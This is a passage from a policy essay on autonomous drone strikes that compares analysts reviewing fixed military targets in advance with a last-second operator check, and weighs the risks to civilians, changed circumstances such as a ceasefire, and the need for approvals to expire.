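Targets that don't move can be reviewed before launch, so review in the last ten minutes may be the wrong standard for them. If analysts spent half an hour on each of 96 fixed military sites, the work would take 48 hours, which six analysts could do in one eight-hour day. They could compare old and new pictures, look for homes nearby and ask a lawyer about doubtful cases. One operator could then launch 96 drones without looking at the pictures, and every target would have had a far more careful individual review than anyone could give it in flight.

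The United States defends this kind of judgment in its 2018 paper. It compares using an autonomous weapon that can operate only inside a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, to firing artillery at that area. It also argues that automation can improve human judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the wider situation.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) concludes more broadly that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a person is in or on the loop and consider how much control people keep over the whole process. After studying recent American operations, CNA (2018) also called for a wider framework for human control and recommended that the United Nations talks focus on outcomes. On either view, the six analysts' day of work counts as human control, and a rushed click just before impact may add little to it.

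The argument is sound for a fixed site whose surroundings stay the same, but much weaker for an area that contains civilians as well as military targets. A headquarters complex may be a military objective as a whole, while a valley with a village in it is not. A sensor that recognizes a military radar by its signal can't detect a family parked beside it.

Circumstances can also change after approval. The American paper gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after approval but before the attack, which would make the attack unintended even though the target was on the list. Advance approval therefore needs an expiry time and a way to withdraw it. Without a working link, only the expiry time can stop drones already in the air.

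A last look could be shorter than a full review if analysts have already reviewed the sites carefully. The operator would compare the approved picture of each site with a new one and decide only whether anything important had changed. At five seconds per site, one person could check 96 sites in eight minutes, within the strike window. This would require scouts over every site, a good video link and an operator who could stay attentive through 96 pairs of nearly identical pictures. A vehicle that the drones have only just found would still need a full review, and at 30 seconds each the operator can check only two a minute.
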